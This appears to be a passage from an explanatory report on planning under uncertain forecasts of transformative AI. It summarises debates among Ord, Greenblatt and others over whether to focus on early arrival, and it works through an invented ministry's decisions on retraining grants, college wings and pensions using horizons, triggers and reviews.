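Ord adds that direct work on AI safety and governance is more valuable now because fewer people are doing it than will be later. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. He doesn't put a number on this effect, so the next table uses three possible values. It shows how many times as valuable as an immediate project a long one has to be, before adjusting for this effect or the risk of finishing too late, to be the better choice.

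| Long project | Value kept | No bonus for early work | Early work counts 1.5 times | Early work counts 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five years, Ord's dates | 80% | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Ten years, Ord's dates | 56% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| Ten years, Kokotajlo's dates | 24% | 4.2 | 6.3 | 12.5 |

People's best option is often several times better than their second best. Ord therefore guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after these adjustments. He points to Giving What We Can, a group he helped start in 2009, which now has more than 10,000 members who give part of their income to charity. The example shows how much a long project can achieve, but because he chose a success, it isn't evidence of how often long projects achieve that much.

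The 80% figure is also a little too high. A book published six months before a transformation has hardly any time to influence anyone, yet it counts in the calculation as a full success. For a project whose benefits build up gradually, a planner should instead count the expected years of use.

### Should planners aim at early arrival?

In a comment on *Broad Timelines*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed that planners should use a wide range but argued that most people should still focus on early arrival. He gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. His main argument, however, is about leverage, the difference that a given amount of work can make:

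- Few people are working on the problem now, so each of them matters more.
- Plans for the near future can be specific, because less will have changed by then.
- An early transformation would be more dangerous, so there is more risk to reduce.
- Work aimed at early arrival usually helps if AI arrives late, while work aimed at late arrival helps less if it comes early.

The blog Multiplier applies this to someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree. In the example, the degree makes each later year of work 40% more valuable until 2036. The first column shows Greenblatt's rough view of when people will make the most important decisions about AI. The second triples the weight of decisions made before 2029, cuts the weight of those made after 2036 to a third, and rescales the total to 100%.

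| Period | Share of important decisions | Share after weighting for leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% |

Without the weights, studying for the degree first scores slightly higher than starting work at once. Starting at once gives 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points up to 2036, and studying first gives 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. With the weights, starting at once scores higher, by 87 to 60.

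The blog post takes its weights from answers to a slightly different survey question and says they could be totally wrong. But the argument works with a factor much smaller than three. Starting work at once is better if early work counts for more than 1.2 times as much as work in 2029–2036, because starting at once adds 15 points early and the degree adds 18 later.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, had already broken the question into parts that people can estimate separately. He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the 50 years after that. The value of early-focused work relative to late-focused work is

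(relative probability) × (relative usefulness of today's work) × (how much more work the late problem will receive)

The last factor reflects diminishing returns. If nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the work done, so doubling the total work halves the value of one more hour. Median guesses by researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute gave 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3, which favors early-focused work. In a second model, where work attracts more people to the field, the medians gave 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which favors late-focused work. Individual guesses varied so much that the first model could give anything from 0.12 to 153.

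Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that a later arrival also gives people time to raise money, train researchers and understand the problem better, and that the benefit of preventing an AI takeover depends on how good the future would be without one. Two Forethought researchers estimate that this value is about 30–50% higher if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 than if it does in 2027, and 55–90% higher than if it does in 2045. They conclude that people who can work on preventing a takeover right away should focus on early arrival, funders on dates nearer 2035, and people trying to improve the future in other ways on dates more than ten years off. They also acknowledge that the order could have been different if they had made the estimates on another day.

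Ord and Greenblatt disagree partly because they have different kinds of work in mind. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord argued that research on a specific danger decades away could have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, because researchers may pick the wrong danger or the wrong approach. He also argued that work that builds skills or attracts people could be worth ten times as much if done early. Greenblatt's points are strongest for specific work on systems like today's, and Ord's for building institutions. Ord also thinks people should specialize, so that someone prepares for each plausible date without everyone having to prepare for all of them.

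Several kinds of evidence could bring the two sides closer. Rapid growth in the number of people working on AI safety would favor Greenblatt, because it would mean that today's work is more neglected than later work. Researchers could also check whether most of the work done around 2020 for an early arrival is still in use, which would show that early work transfers well. Ord's case would be stronger if a full list of long projects started ten years ago, including the failures, showed that many had produced benefits worth several times the effort put into them.

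For the ministry, others' neglect of early arrival is a weaker reason to focus on it, because the ministry has to serve workers whenever AI arrives and nobody else will run its colleges. Preparation for early arrival can still help if AI arrives later. For example, a plan for paying benefits quickly after sudden layoffs would be useful in 2028 and in 2048. Ord thinks governments give early arrival too little attention, even if some AI safety researchers give it too much.

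### Four forms of horizon

Ministry officials can turn a wide distribution into a plan in four main ways.

| Form | Fits when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One end date | The decision's effects end at a known time | Hides anything that happens later |
| Nested horizons: detail nearby, ranges and scenarios further out | The decision has both early and late effects | Officials may ignore the outer horizons |
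| Milestone: "when X happens, do Y" | The right action depends on an event more than on a date | The event may be hard to recognize or come too late |
| Rolling horizon: a fixed number of years, renewed at set reviews | Officials can change the decision cheaply | Costs just beyond the end never come into view |

In Wiblin's interview, Ord gives an example that suits nested horizons. Some experts think a volcano near a town could erupt within a year, and others say ten years or more. The town can't build earthworks to divert the lava within a year, so it needs an evacuation plan now. It should also start on the earthworks, because a later eruption could leave time to finish them.

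A milestone works only if it leaves enough time to act. If a ministry needs three years to build a college and the milestone comes one year before employers need its graduates, the college will open two years after that need begins.

Planners who use a rolling horizon need a way to review it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a method that Kokotajlo uses. The planner writes a detailed forecast, waits, checks whether events are roughly following the predicted path, and estimates how fast they are moving along it. Suppose the forecast puts a change 40 months away, and after a year events have reached only the point predicted for month nine. They are moving at 75% of the predicted pace, and at that pace the remaining 31 months of the forecast will take about 41 months. The planner would now expect the change about 53 months after the original forecast.

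This corrects the speed of a forecast but not its direction. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that China would merge its AI projects in mid-2026, but the update's forecasters said they would probably have heard if this had happened.

### The ministry's plan

The ministry can now combine the earlier steps. The country, its costs and benefits, the equal weights, and the delays after transformation used below are all invented.

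**Decisions and lead times.** The retraining grant runs to 2030, the college to 2070 and the pension promise to 2091. The college takes three years to build, and officials now split it into two wings. Each wing costs $60 million and would bring in $3 million a year for 40 years from 2030. One teaches office skills, including programming, and the other teaches laboratory and care work.

The pension's horizon is still measured in calendar years. For the college, the period from now to 2070 will contain as many person-years as the period since 1944, and two and a half times as much output as all the years since AD 1. By either measure, officials can't assume that jobs in 2070 will resemble today's.

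The next table gives three views of when transformation will arrive. The first column uses a constant 2.1% chance per year, which is close to the expert panel's answers. The other two use the dates from *Broad Timelines*, with the gaps filled in and Kokotajlo's 2070 figure assumed.

| Arrival by the end of | Expert panel | Ord | Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 16% | 50% | 25% |
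| 2036 | 19% | 44% | 76% | 46% |
| 2050 | 40% | 63% | 90% | 64% |
| 2070 | 61% | 75% | 92% | 76% |

The average is rough because the three columns use different thresholds.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of AI progress with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while experts underestimated it less. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, because developments they expected within six months took six to 18. Officials therefore shouldn't rely on the panel's dates alone, though 18 months is a short test for forecasts that run to 2070.

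Because employment is harder to forecast than AI ability, the ministry forecasts individual occupations only to 2030 and uses ranges and scenarios after that.

**After transformation.** In Wiblin's interview, Ord suggests that even a superintelligent system might need six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. Officials assume that the office wing becomes worthless five years after AI arrives and the laboratory wing 15 years after. For each year, they multiply the $3 million benefit by the chance that the wing is still useful. The office wing is useful in 2041 only if AI hasn't arrived by 2036. The chance of that is 54%, so the expected benefit for 2041 is about $1.6 million.

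| Wing (cost $60 million) | No transformation | Expert panel | Ord | Kokotajlo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | $120 million | $83 million | $61 million | $31 million | $58 million |
| Laboratory and care | $120 million | $99 million | $81 million | $58 million | $79 million |

On average, the laboratory wing is worth building now and the office wing falls just short. Moving all of Kokotajlo's dates two years earlier, a rough allowance for the November update, lowers the office wing's average by only about $1 million, because the wing already had little time under those dates.

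If the ministry waits until the end of 2033 to decide on the office wing, there is a 63% chance that AI won't have arrived. If it hasn't, a wing that opens in 2037 would bring an expected $64 million, slightly more than it costs. But waiting lowers the expected gain from the laboratory wing from $19 million to $12 million, because the ministry loses seven years of benefits and might never build it.

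These sums leave out discounting. At a 1% rate, the laboratory wing's benefits are worth about $68 million, still more than it costs. At 3% they are worth $52 million, so on these assumptions the ministry shouldn't build it. Even at 1%, the office wing's benefits would fall short in 2033, at about $55 million, unless its prospects had improved by then.

**Final horizons.** With a 1% discount rate, the ministry could adopt this plan:

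| Decision | Form | Horizon | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining grant | One end date | 2030 | Every year, with the budget |
| Laboratory wing: build now | Nested: occupations to 2030, ranges to 2050, scenarios to 2070 | 2070 | Every three years |
| Office wing: wait | Milestone, with a deadline for deciding | 2070 | By the end of 2033 |
| Pension promise | Nested: number of pensioners, then scenarios for cost | 2091, or later if people live longer | Every five years |

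Some news should trigger a review before the scheduled date. Officials should write down in advance what they will measure and how they will respond. Suppose they choose a fall of one-fifth in vacancies for junior office workers by the end of 2028. They think this has a 90% chance if Kokotajlo's dates are right, 50% if Ord's are, and 25% if the panel's are. If it happens, the weights on the three views move from a third each to 55%, 30% and 15%, and the chance of arrival by 2036 rises from 46% to 58%. If it doesn't, the chance of arrival by 2036 falls to 32%. Officials should then also adjust for the two years that have passed.

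Forecasts of AI ability can supply other triggers. One is AI completing eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts for this of 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. If AI reaches that level before 2028, it will have progressed faster than all three groups forecast. The ministry should use such a trigger alongside a measure of jobs, because programming tests alone don't show what will happen to laboratory technicians.

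### Common mistakes with dates

Readers can easily mistake a named year for a prediction. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. According to *Broad Timelines*, Kokotajlo's dates had moved later by the time the group was writing the scenario, so 2027 had become an illustrative early case. Many news outlets still reported 2027 as a precise prediction. Ord writes that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened, and he worries that the scenario's authors will lose credibility if 2027 passes uneventfully.

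The ministry can avoid this by publishing at least two dates with their odds. From its combined estimate, it could report that transformative AI has about a one-in-four chance of arriving by 2030 and an even chance by the late 2030s. It should also define "transformative" so that readers don't compare its dates with forecasts of something else.

Officials may also choose whichever credible date suits them. A minister who wants to open the office wing can cite the expert panel and promise $83 million in benefits, while an opponent can cite Kokotajlo and predict $31 million. Neither has accounted for the possibility that the other's date is right. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

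Waiting for certainty fails because the uncertainty will probably last until the transformation is under way, when there is time only for hurried responses. The ministry's delay on the office wing is different because officials have worked out what they lose by waiting, and because the delay has a deadline, without which they could still be waiting in 2040.

Plans also go wrong when nobody reviews them. A ministry that copied forecasters' dates at the end of 2025 and never checked again would have missed later revisions. In the post *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*, everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. Reacting to every change would also be costly, since officials can't redesign a building every quarter. At each review, they only need to ask whether the new dates would change a choice they can still make. For the laboratory wing,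 they can change the building plans until they sign the contract, and afterward only what is taught there.
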